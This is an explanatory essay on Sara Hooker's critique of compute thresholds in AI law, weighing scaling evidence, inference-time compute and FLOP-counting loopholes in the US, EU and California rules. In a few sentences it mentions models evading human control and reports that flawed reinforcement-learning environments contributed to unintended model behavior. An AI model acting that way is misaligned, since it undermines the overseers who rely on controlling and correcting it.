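# Sara Hooker's critique of compute thresholds for governing AI

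## What compute thresholds are and what Hooker's essay argues

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Developers whose models exceed it take on extra duties, such as reporting to a government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The United States adopted a threshold in 2023, the European Union in 2024 and California in 2025. In July 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, an essay against the practice. She concluded that the thresholds then in place were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

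### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has traveled, so FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

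Dividing the total number of operations by the speed gives the training time. A data center running constantly at a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^25 operations in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, and 10^26 in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they reach only part of the peak speed.

A developer can estimate the total before a run begins. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter costs about six operations: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how the parameter should change. This gives the standard estimate

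C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text. The estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just over the European line and about an eighth of the American one. The formula covers one training run of a standard design; what else a developer ought to count is a matter of dispute.

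### From computation to risk

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for risk. They reason that more compute lowers a model's loss, that lower loss means greater capability, and that greater capability means greater risk.

Loss is the error in a model's predictions. For a language model, it is usually the error in predicting the next token of a text. Loss falls as training compute rises, along curves regular enough that researchers call them scaling laws. This relationship is the best-supported part of the chain. Hooker accepts that the curves have held for loss, though she notes that some published results have been hard to replicate.

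A model's capabilities are the things it can do, such as pass an exam, write working code or plan an experiment. Pistillo and colleagues, who favor thresholds, write that compute corresponds to capabilities too, "but not in a smooth and predictable way." They give the example of early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. A regulator who saw only the loss curve would have had little warning of the jump.

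How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on factors outside the training run. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that accompanied Hooker's essay, lists three: what the training data contained, where people deploy the model, and how much work the developer put into making it safe. A model that searches a historical archive and a similar model that summarizes hospital notes can have the same training compute, but their errors can have very different consequences. The primer compares using compute to gauge risk with judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, without considering whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

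Regulators use compute mostly because the alternatives are harder to administer. Pistillo and colleagues argue that developers can estimate compute before training and outsiders can verify it afterwards. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold also leaves universities and small firms alone. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the European threshold at tens of millions of euros. Hooker grants that the number of operations does not change with the make of chip, and that the few cloud companies that host most training could perhaps infer it. Even defenders of the method tend to make modest claims for it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls it "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and cites Hooker for the imprecision.

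### The laws

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. Its compute thresholds triggered only reporting requirements. Companies did not need a license to cross them, and their models did not have to pass a test. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful models with both civilian and military uses. These reports had to cover the companies' training plans, who held the finished model's weights (its parameters), how the companies protected those weights from theft, and how the model performed when testers tried to draw out dangerous behavior. Until the Secretary defined the technical conditions more fully, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models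 trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report.

These numbers were placeholders. The Secretary was to replace them and then update the conditions "as needed on a regular basis." President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, which ended the duties.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a lower threshold with heavier consequences. It applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and is used to identify those with "systemic risk," roughly the potential of the most advanced models to cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities," which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

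At least on paper, Article 52 lets companies rebut the presumption and lets the Commission add models below the compute threshold. The provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notice, it may submit evidence that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the evidence does not persuade the Commission, the model stays in the class. The Commission can add a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using a list of criteria that includes training compute among others.

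*Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the additional duties of providers of models in this class: they must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and keep the model secure against cyberattack. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

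The Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation. Article 51 directs it to amend the threshold, or to supplement the accompanying benchmarks and indicators, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The Commission had not changed the threshold as of July 27, 2026, the date of the Act's current consolidated text. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, did not alter Article 51 either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo judged the package as a whole to be more cosmetic than real.

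California adopted a compute threshold on its second attempt. When Hooker wrote her essay, the state legislature was debating Senate Bill 1047, which also defined its scope by compute. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and urged legislators to provide for replacing the metric as well as the threshold value. Newsom signed a new bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

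California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, disclose summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models.

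The revenue test only adds duties for companies that have crossed the compute threshold. A company with billions in revenue has no duties under these provisions if all its models stay under 10^26 operations, however capable they are. The legislators seem to have recognized this gap, because they concede in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions, but any change to the threshold would have to come from the legislature.

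Hooker calls the American and European compute thresholds "hard coded," which is only partly true of the legal texts. Both thresholds came with a procedure for revising them, and the European rules also allow exceptions for models on either side of the threshold. But someone has to start the revision procedure, and the European threshold was unchanged two years after the AI Act became law.

### The essay

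Hooker posted the essay on July 8, 2024, and a revised version with the same conclusion on July 30. The revised abstract is shorter and omits a remark that no model then in use met the criteria of the executive order, though the remark remains in the body of the essay. Hooker thought it significant that no model met the criteria, because this meant the American threshold was a precaution against models that did not yet exist and did not cover the models people were using, which had known problems of bias, false information and leaked private data.

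When she wrote the essay, Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models and sells them to businesses. Cohere had a stake in how regulators sort models, and Hooker cites two of its own, Command R and Aya 23, among the small models that beat much larger ones. She also warns that a single threshold could penalize models that serve many languages, as the Aya models are meant to. Most of her claims can be checked against other people's data, so her affiliation matters less than it would if readers had to take her word for them.

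Hooker opens with two historical disasters. Europeans could not contain the plague in the fourteenth century because they did not know what spread it. London's authorities knew in 1666 that the city could burn, but they acted too slowly when it did. Good policy has to get both the source of the risk and the response right, so Hooker asks whether compute, measured in FLOP, is a meaningful way to estimate a model's risk, and whether a fixed compute threshold is an effective response to that risk.

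Her answer to both is largely no, and she sets it out as five recommendations, although the first two are closer to diagnoses:

1. Policymakers should recognize that the relationship between compute and risk is changing quickly, since small models keep improving and developers can add to a model's abilities with computation that they spend after training.
2. They should not assume that anyone can say which abilities will appear at which scale, because the record of such predictions is poor.
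3. If they go on using FLOP, they should specify exactly how to count them, or developers will find ways around the line.
4. Governments should state openly which risks worry them and where they are spending their limited staff and money.
5. A dynamic threshold, which moves with the models released each year, should replace the fixed one, and it should rank models by an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

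Hooker's fourth complaint is a little unfair to the executive order, which defined the models it covered partly by dangers such as helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. SB 53, written after the essay, goes further by quantifying catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The complaint does hold for the 10^26 threshold, because neither text explains how that number follows from those dangers.

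The Cohere primer turns the essay into advice for officials, in a milder tone. It proposes dynamic thresholds, clearer rules for counting FLOP, and additional criteria such as the setting a model will operate in and how many people it may affect. It also says that compute thresholds are not "entirely without merit."

Hooker writes that she tries to understand the strongest counterarguments to her ideas, and she sought out opponents before publishing. Her acknowledgments thank several researchers who have defended compute thresholds, including Lennart Heim. Two months before her essay appeared, Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention. They also called it "one tool among many" and insufficient by itself. Hooker would keep compute as one of several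 measures in her index. Neither side thinks compute measures risk directly, and much of their disagreement is empirical and concerns how closely compute still tracks what models can do.

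## Whether training compute still tracks capability and risk

Hooker accepts that more compute has usually produced better models, but she argues that developers have found several substitutes for training compute, so the capability they get from each operation keeps changing. If she is right, a model's total FLOP becomes a poorer guide to what the model can do each year.

### Substitutes for training compute

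Better data is the simplest substitute for training compute. If a developer can discard half of the training tokens without making the model worse, the 6ND estimate of training compute also falls by half. Hooker cites a large body of work on removing duplicates, pruning poor examples and prioritizing useful ones.

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher." The student learns from worked answers instead of raw web pages, so it can perform equally well with fewer parameters or less text. The 6ND estimate for the student leaves out the teacher's compute, although a law may require developers to count some of it.

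Post-training covers the stages that follow the first large training run on broad data. Fine-tuning a model on instructions and good answers, and then on people's preferences between answers, makes it far more useful for little extra compute. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and is rewarded for success, can add a great deal more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares OpenAI models' pre-training loss with their scores on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made scaling laws widely known. His figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*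 (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

These scores weaken the case for pre-training loss as a measure more than the case for total training compute. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and California's law counts that compute.

A change of architecture, the design of the network, can alter the relationship between compute and performance. Hooker's examples are convolutional networks for images and the transformer for language. She expects another such change because present networks learn inefficiently. Training minimizes the average error, which rare facts affect little, so developers enlarge the entire network to capture a small share of unusual cases. This argument may also help her opponents, because if scale mainly adds rare knowledge, a small model could do well on common tests and still lack the specialist knowledge that worries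 regulators.

Developers can also use compute after training, when someone runs the model. With this inference-time compute, the model can write out its reasoning, produce many answers from which the developer's software picks the best, or read a whole book along with the question. Hooker cites an estimate that such methods bring gains of 5 to 20 times. The estimate comes from a 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and colleagues, who measured gains by how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, not by the rise in test scores. For most of the methods they surveyed, it was more than 5 times as much, and for some more than 20. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, would perform on the relevant tests like an unaided model trained with 10^26.

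### The leaderboard evidence

Hooker's data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face ranked openly available models. Over two years, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. More and more of the large models submitted scored below the best small model. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters.

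Some of the rise in scores may come from problems with the tests. Hugging Face replaced them in June 2024, partly because they had become too easy and partly because some newer models showed signs of having been trained on the questions.

A bigger difficulty is that Hooker compares models by parameters, while the laws set their thresholds in operations. A small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. The totals below come from the formula 6ND, using the parameter counts (N) and training token counts (D) that developers published.

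| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama-3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama-3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
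| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion active per token, of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Llama-3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, so that comparison supports Hooker. But it used nearly twice as much as BLOOM, which was trained on only about two tokens per parameter. Any model with 8 billion parameters passes BLOOM's total once it has been trained on about 8 trillion tokens. Aya 23's win over BLOOM is therefore not evidence, by itself, that a model trained with less compute beat one trained with more.

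Parameter count has become a worse proxy for compute over time. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that models have been shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute. Developers accept this inefficiency because smaller models are cheaper to run.

The small models in Hooker's examples were also newer than the large ones they beat, and they were not the strongest models of their time. Among models of the same age from the same developer, the one trained with more compute still tends to perform better. Meta released Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B on the same day. The larger used nearly nine times the training compute and scored 82% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 68% for the smaller. OpenAI also released the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b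 together. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger, which used nine times the training compute, performed better at every inference budget.

DeepSeek-V3 supports Hooker's argument better than any example in her essay. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it five months after Meta's Llama-3.1 405B and reported that it did better on most benchmarks, though training it took less than a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network, so the compute estimate counts only the 37 billion parameters active for each token. That estimate is about a third of the European threshold of 10^25 operations, so a regulator who looked only at models above the threshold would have examined Llama-3.1 405B and missed DeepSeek-V3.

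### Who gains from better methods

Supporters of thresholds can accept that training is becoming more efficient. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of this. The access effect lets more developers reach an existing level of performance, and the performance effect lets the companies with the most compute reach higher performance. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, may still appear first in the largest training runs, even as older capabilities spread to developers with far smaller budgets.

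This reply is stronger if the best methods help large training runs most. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, writes that many algorithmic improvements help little at small scale and more as training compute grows. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A frontier company would gain much more from that method than a small laboratory.

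In the long run, diminishing returns might erase the leader's advantage. Scaling laws have roughly the form

L = E + k / C^a

where L is loss, C is training compute, k and a are positive constants, and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. As loss approaches the floor, each tenfold increase in compute takes off a smaller slice. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses laws of this kind to compare a leader whose compute budget grows exponentially with a developer who always spends $1,000 on training. The leader pulls ahead at first, and then the gap narrows. But the gap in this model is a gap in loss, and a small difference in loss can separate a model that fails at a task from one that succeeds. The result is a reason to doubt that large runs will always be far ahead, without showing that they have stopped being ahead now.

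A similar reply applies to distillation. A student model needs a strong teacher, which somebody must already have trained, usually with a lot of compute. A regulator who had examined the teacher would have some warning of what its students could do. But this reply depends on the teacher being a larger model, and inference-time compute is another way to get a strong teacher.

### Longer thinking in place of more training

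Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that heavy use of inference-time compute could break training thresholds altogether. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested a rule of thumb for the trade:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of added inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. That increase is four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and is worth 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model would perform as if it had been trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP. Its actual training compute would be a tenth of the European threshold, but it would perform like a model well above the American one. An increase of this size is plausible, since OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini,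 its smallest reasoning model.

Ord thinks adding inference compute to the legal total would not be a simple fix, because the total would then depend on how people used the model. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument in August 2026, during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team proposes a treaty based on training thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla sorted public benchmark results by the models' training compute and the number of tokens they generated. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given amount of inference. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that reducing training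 compute by one order of magnitude requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, although these two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Ord's rule implies a figure of 1.4, since 1 divided by 0.7 is about 1.4. The test therefore supports Ord's exchange rate, but it casts doubt on how far a developer can use it. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped improving after a certain number of tokens, which would probably halt a 10^24 model well before it matched a 10^27 one. But on most of the benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens before they stopped improving, and the analysis left out repeated sampling, where a model attempts a problem many times. Tillman (2026) writes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving with far more compute per task than they ever used in training.

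Ord's other argument is harder to answer. A developer can let a model think for a long time, keep the best results, and train a new version to produce them directly. The new version does better still when given the same long thinking time, and its best results are used to train the next version. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, its Go program. The program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves, and DeepMind then trained it to predict the moves the search favored. The developer does not need a bigger model to produce the training data, because the same model can produce it with more time to think.

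Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether AI companies run such a loop with language models, but the conditions for it are improving quickly. The cost of running a model of a given ability through one standard set of tests has been falling by a median factor of about 73 per year, which also makes generating training data cheaper.

### The evidence from 2026

Hooker made a broader case in a later paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Dubach (2026) reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that she reused the same pairs of models and argued that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, with results on practical tasks "murky or inconsistent." She expects future progress to come from inference-time compute, synthetic data and better ways for people to interact with models. Inference and synthetic data can both use enormous amounts of compute, so much of what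 she describes could be compute moving out of pre-training. That would be a problem for a law that counts only training compute, but it would not mean that scaling is close to ending.

Pre-training may still be yielding gains. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that the race to scale it up was not over, though it reports that the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 encouraged the view that those gains had ended. OpenAI has since published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Their chart plots loss against release date, so it does not separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better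 methods.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included models that had advanced the frontier, and some had used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a later clarification that the totals include post-training, so the companies' shift toward reinforcement learning does not explain the low totals.

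This is the best evidence yet for Hooker's view of fixed thresholds. In 2023 the American threshold was higher than the training compute of any existing model. Three years later, Anthropic, one of the leading companies, was advancing the frontier with models that fell below it. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its compute totals may not be typical, but a threshold that misses frontier models from a leading company has already failed at its main purpose. Anthropic now favors a lower threshold.

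McCandlish still called compute an important foundation of AI development, and his statement leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and newer methods are about three times as efficient, as Nesov supposed, matching it would take about 10^26 and surpassing it would take more. The numbers are guesses, but they show how a company can release frontier models below the threshold while its best models still come from its largest runs.

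The claim that compute no longer matters is different from the claim that a fixed amount of compute no longer marks the frontier. A model's effective compute is A × C, where C is the number of operations and A is algorithmic efficiency. The first claim means that raising C while holding A constant no longer improves a model. The Llama and gpt-oss pairs are evidence against it, as are Ruiloba Portilla's results. The second claim requires only that A keeps rising. If A tripled every year, performance that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, in late 2026, which is below the European threshold too.

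The true rate at which A rises is uncertain. Ord cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model had been falling about fourfold a year, but part of that came from cheaper chips, which do not reduce the number of operations. Even a much slower rise in A would eventually make a fixed threshold out of date, so Hooker's case against one does not depend on scaling coming to an end. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier." This is right if it means that other factors also matter, but much too strong if it means that compute has little effect.

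Compute tracks risk even less closely than it tracks capability. Hooker accepts that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of what they have memorized, but these tendencies appear far below either threshold. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning may be more likely than pre-training to produce unintended behavior, 凤凰网科技 reported. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning could make a model riskier without increasing the total.

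## Whether a fixed number can be chosen and measured

Even if a given amount of compute always produced the same capability, legislators would still have to choose a threshold and tell developers how to count their compute. Hooker thinks they have failed at both. She argues that nobody can predict the scale at which a dangerous ability will appear, and that the rules for counting FLOP are loose enough for developers to exploit.

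### Predicting abilities from scale

To justify a threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a legislator would want evidence that some dangerous ability tends to appear at about that scale. Scaling laws do not provide this evidence, because they predict loss rather than abilities. Hooker writes that plots of scores on particular tasks against compute are often irregular, and that a simple power law does not always fit them. Researchers also frequently fit their curves to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires a trained model and training is expensive.

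Forecasts become less reliable the further they extend beyond the data. A developer planning its next model may need a forecast only one order of magnitude beyond its data, but a law meant to last for years needs one that reaches much further. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^-0.05, and a researcher with few data points estimates the exponent at -0.06. If the two curves agree at the edge of the data, the forecast is about 2 percent too low one order of magnitude further on and 11 percent too low five orders further on. The researcher still has to predict an ability from the loss.

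Hooker acknowledges that forecasts of performance from compute are much better for some tasks than for others. Performance at generating code, for example, has followed a fairly predictable power law over ten orders of magnitude of compute. She therefore wants policymakers to name the risks and the range of compute that concern them.

Heim and Koessler accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* that capabilities can jump while loss falls smoothly, but they suggest that some of the jumps are only apparent, because people often score a task as right or wrong while the underlying ability improves gradually. If a model must get ten steps right to complete a task, raising its reliability on each step from 80 to 90 to 95 percent raises its success rate on the whole task from 11 to 35 to 60 percent. A tester who scored only whole tasks would see a sudden gain that could have been anticipated by measuring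 single steps. Heim and Koessler admit that finding the right gradual measure is itself hard, so their answer is more useful for explaining past jumps than for predicting new ones.

Multiple-choice tests add more noise. A model that gives the correct answer a 30 percent probability gets the question right if the other three options have 25, 25 and 20 percent, but wrong if one of them has 40 percent. Its loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. How models spread probability over wrong answers fluctuates with scale, which helps explain why test scores are much harder to forecast than loss.

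Forecasts of test scores have improved since Hooker wrote. Researchers have used small models to predict the scores of larger ones, the largest with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens. The predictions came within 2 percentage points on four of eight common tests, but had an average error of 6.9 points on the other four. However, training a model of that size takes about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the European threshold, and the tests covered subjects such as general knowledge and common sense, not weapons or hacking.

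*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting how well models will work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Some methods predict a test score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a measure of overall ability and then use that to predict the score. The paper's own forecasts of future agents start from release date instead of compute. Release date reflects better data and algorithms as well as larger training runs, so it may well be the better predictor, but a legislator cannot use it to decide where to set a compute threshold.

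Regulators can also choose the number by looking at existing models. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Regulators who set the threshold at 10^25 are therefore judging that models like GPT-4 deserve examination. A threshold of 10^26 implies that no existing model seems dangerous, even with everything developers add after pre-training, but that the next ones might be. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a margin of about an order of magnitude for future improvements in post-training.

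This method avoids most of Hooker's objection, because nobody has to say which ability appears at which scale. It also fits the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a number chosen this way reflects the frontier on a particular date, and nobody can be sure how long it will stay accurate. A forecaster who extended OpenAI's pre-training loss trend from 2022 through 2025 would have badly underestimated the 2026 models, given the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated.

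### The biological threshold

Hooker's best example of a badly chosen number is the American order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, and many others came within a factor of ten. In her view, these models did not pose a clearly different risk from earlier ones, so the threshold did not mark a point where risk increased.

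Hooker does not cite safety tests of these models, and a low threshold for reporting will always include some harmless ones. But defenders of compute thresholds offer little defense of the number. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. Specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many more developers can build them, and data quality matters more to what they can do. There is also little research on whether scaling laws hold for them.

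The wording also let developers avoid the biological threshold. It applied only to models trained on "primarily" biological data, so a developer could keep that data below half of the total and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Hooker mentions Galactica, a science model from Meta that can work with biological sequences although most of its training data was not biological. With 120 billion parameters and 450 billion training tokens, it took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, three times the biological threshold, but it would probably not have counted as a biological model.

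### Counting operations

Hooker recommends that the compute total for a mixture-of-experts model include every expert, not just the few that process each token. Developers can avoid having to choose between these methods by counting the operations their chips perform, which include an expert's work only on the tokens it receives. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the table above. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula 6ND would give 6 × 10^25, but about 94 percent of those operations never took place. DeepSeek-V3 may be more capable than one would expect from its total, but that is a weakness of compute as a proxy, and a different way of counting would only hide it.

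Low-precision arithmetic is a harder case. Developers can store a model's numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and operations on shorter numbers use fewer resources but are less exact. The American order set the same threshold for integer and floating-point operations, which Hooker thinks makes no sense because a low-precision operation may contribute less to performance. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer who trained with integers might avoid its threshold. Heim and Koessler see the same problem and advise the EU to write "operations" instead.

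The loophole is narrower than Hooker implies. Eight-bit numbers can be floating-point numbers, and operations on those that are count under the AI Act. Developers also often reduce precision after training to make a model cheaper to run, which doesn't change the training total. If they train at lower precision, their chips can perform more operations per second, so the total for a run of the same length tends to rise. A law that counts all operations equally is then more likely to cover the model than to miss it.

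Hooker makes an error in her appendix when she distinguishes theoretical from practical FLOP. She defines theoretical FLOP as a processor's maximum performance according to its specifications, and measured FLOP as its actual performance. Both are speeds, in FLOP/s, and the laws set no threshold for the speed at which a developer trains a model. A few lines later, she writes that developers can lower theoretical FLOP by removing some of a model's connections. This reduces the number of operations in a training run but doesn't change a chip's peak speed.

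An invented example shows how much the difference matters. A developer runs 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP/s, for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. At peak speed they would perform

16,000 × 0.989 × 10^15 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

which is over the American threshold. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they reach 40 percent of their peak on average, they perform about 4.9 × 10^25 operations, which is less than half of that threshold. The AI Act refers to the computation "used" for training, and the American order to the quantity of computing power used, so the lower figure is the right one in both cases. Hooker is in good company here. Heim and Koessler illustrate training compute with a single A100 chip that performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, which is its peak speed multiplied by the time, though they add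 in a note that they have simplified.

They also acknowledge that there was no standard way to measure compute, and they recommend the 2024 guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Specifically, they favor calculating the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, as 6ND does, rather than from the chips' running time.

The two approaches can give different answers. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If they repeat the whole prediction step, their chips perform about 8ND operations instead of 6ND, a third more. Heim and Koessler consider such differences unimportant because the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, which means it grows by a third in only two and a half months. Their argument is reasonable for most models, but not for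 one whose developer plans to stop training just below the threshold.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the existing rules all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Cloud companies could do part of the verification now, since their billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long. But those records do not cover a developer's own data center or add up a run split between providers. Nvidia's H100 chips have built-in FLOP counters, but these were designed for debugging and are not secure against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

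### Deciding which operations belong to a model

It can be unclear which operations belong to a particular model, even after they have been counted. Developers often release a model after pre-training, and other companies then train it further. Some combine models that they trained separately. Hooker wrote that existing legislation did not specify how to handle these cases, and that thresholds "completely ignored" improvements such as distillation.

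Hooker was right that the American order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Her claim fits the AI Act less well, because under Recital 111, which Heim and Koessler quote, the cumulative total includes activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning." A recital explains a law and helps courts interpret it, but does not create duties by itself.

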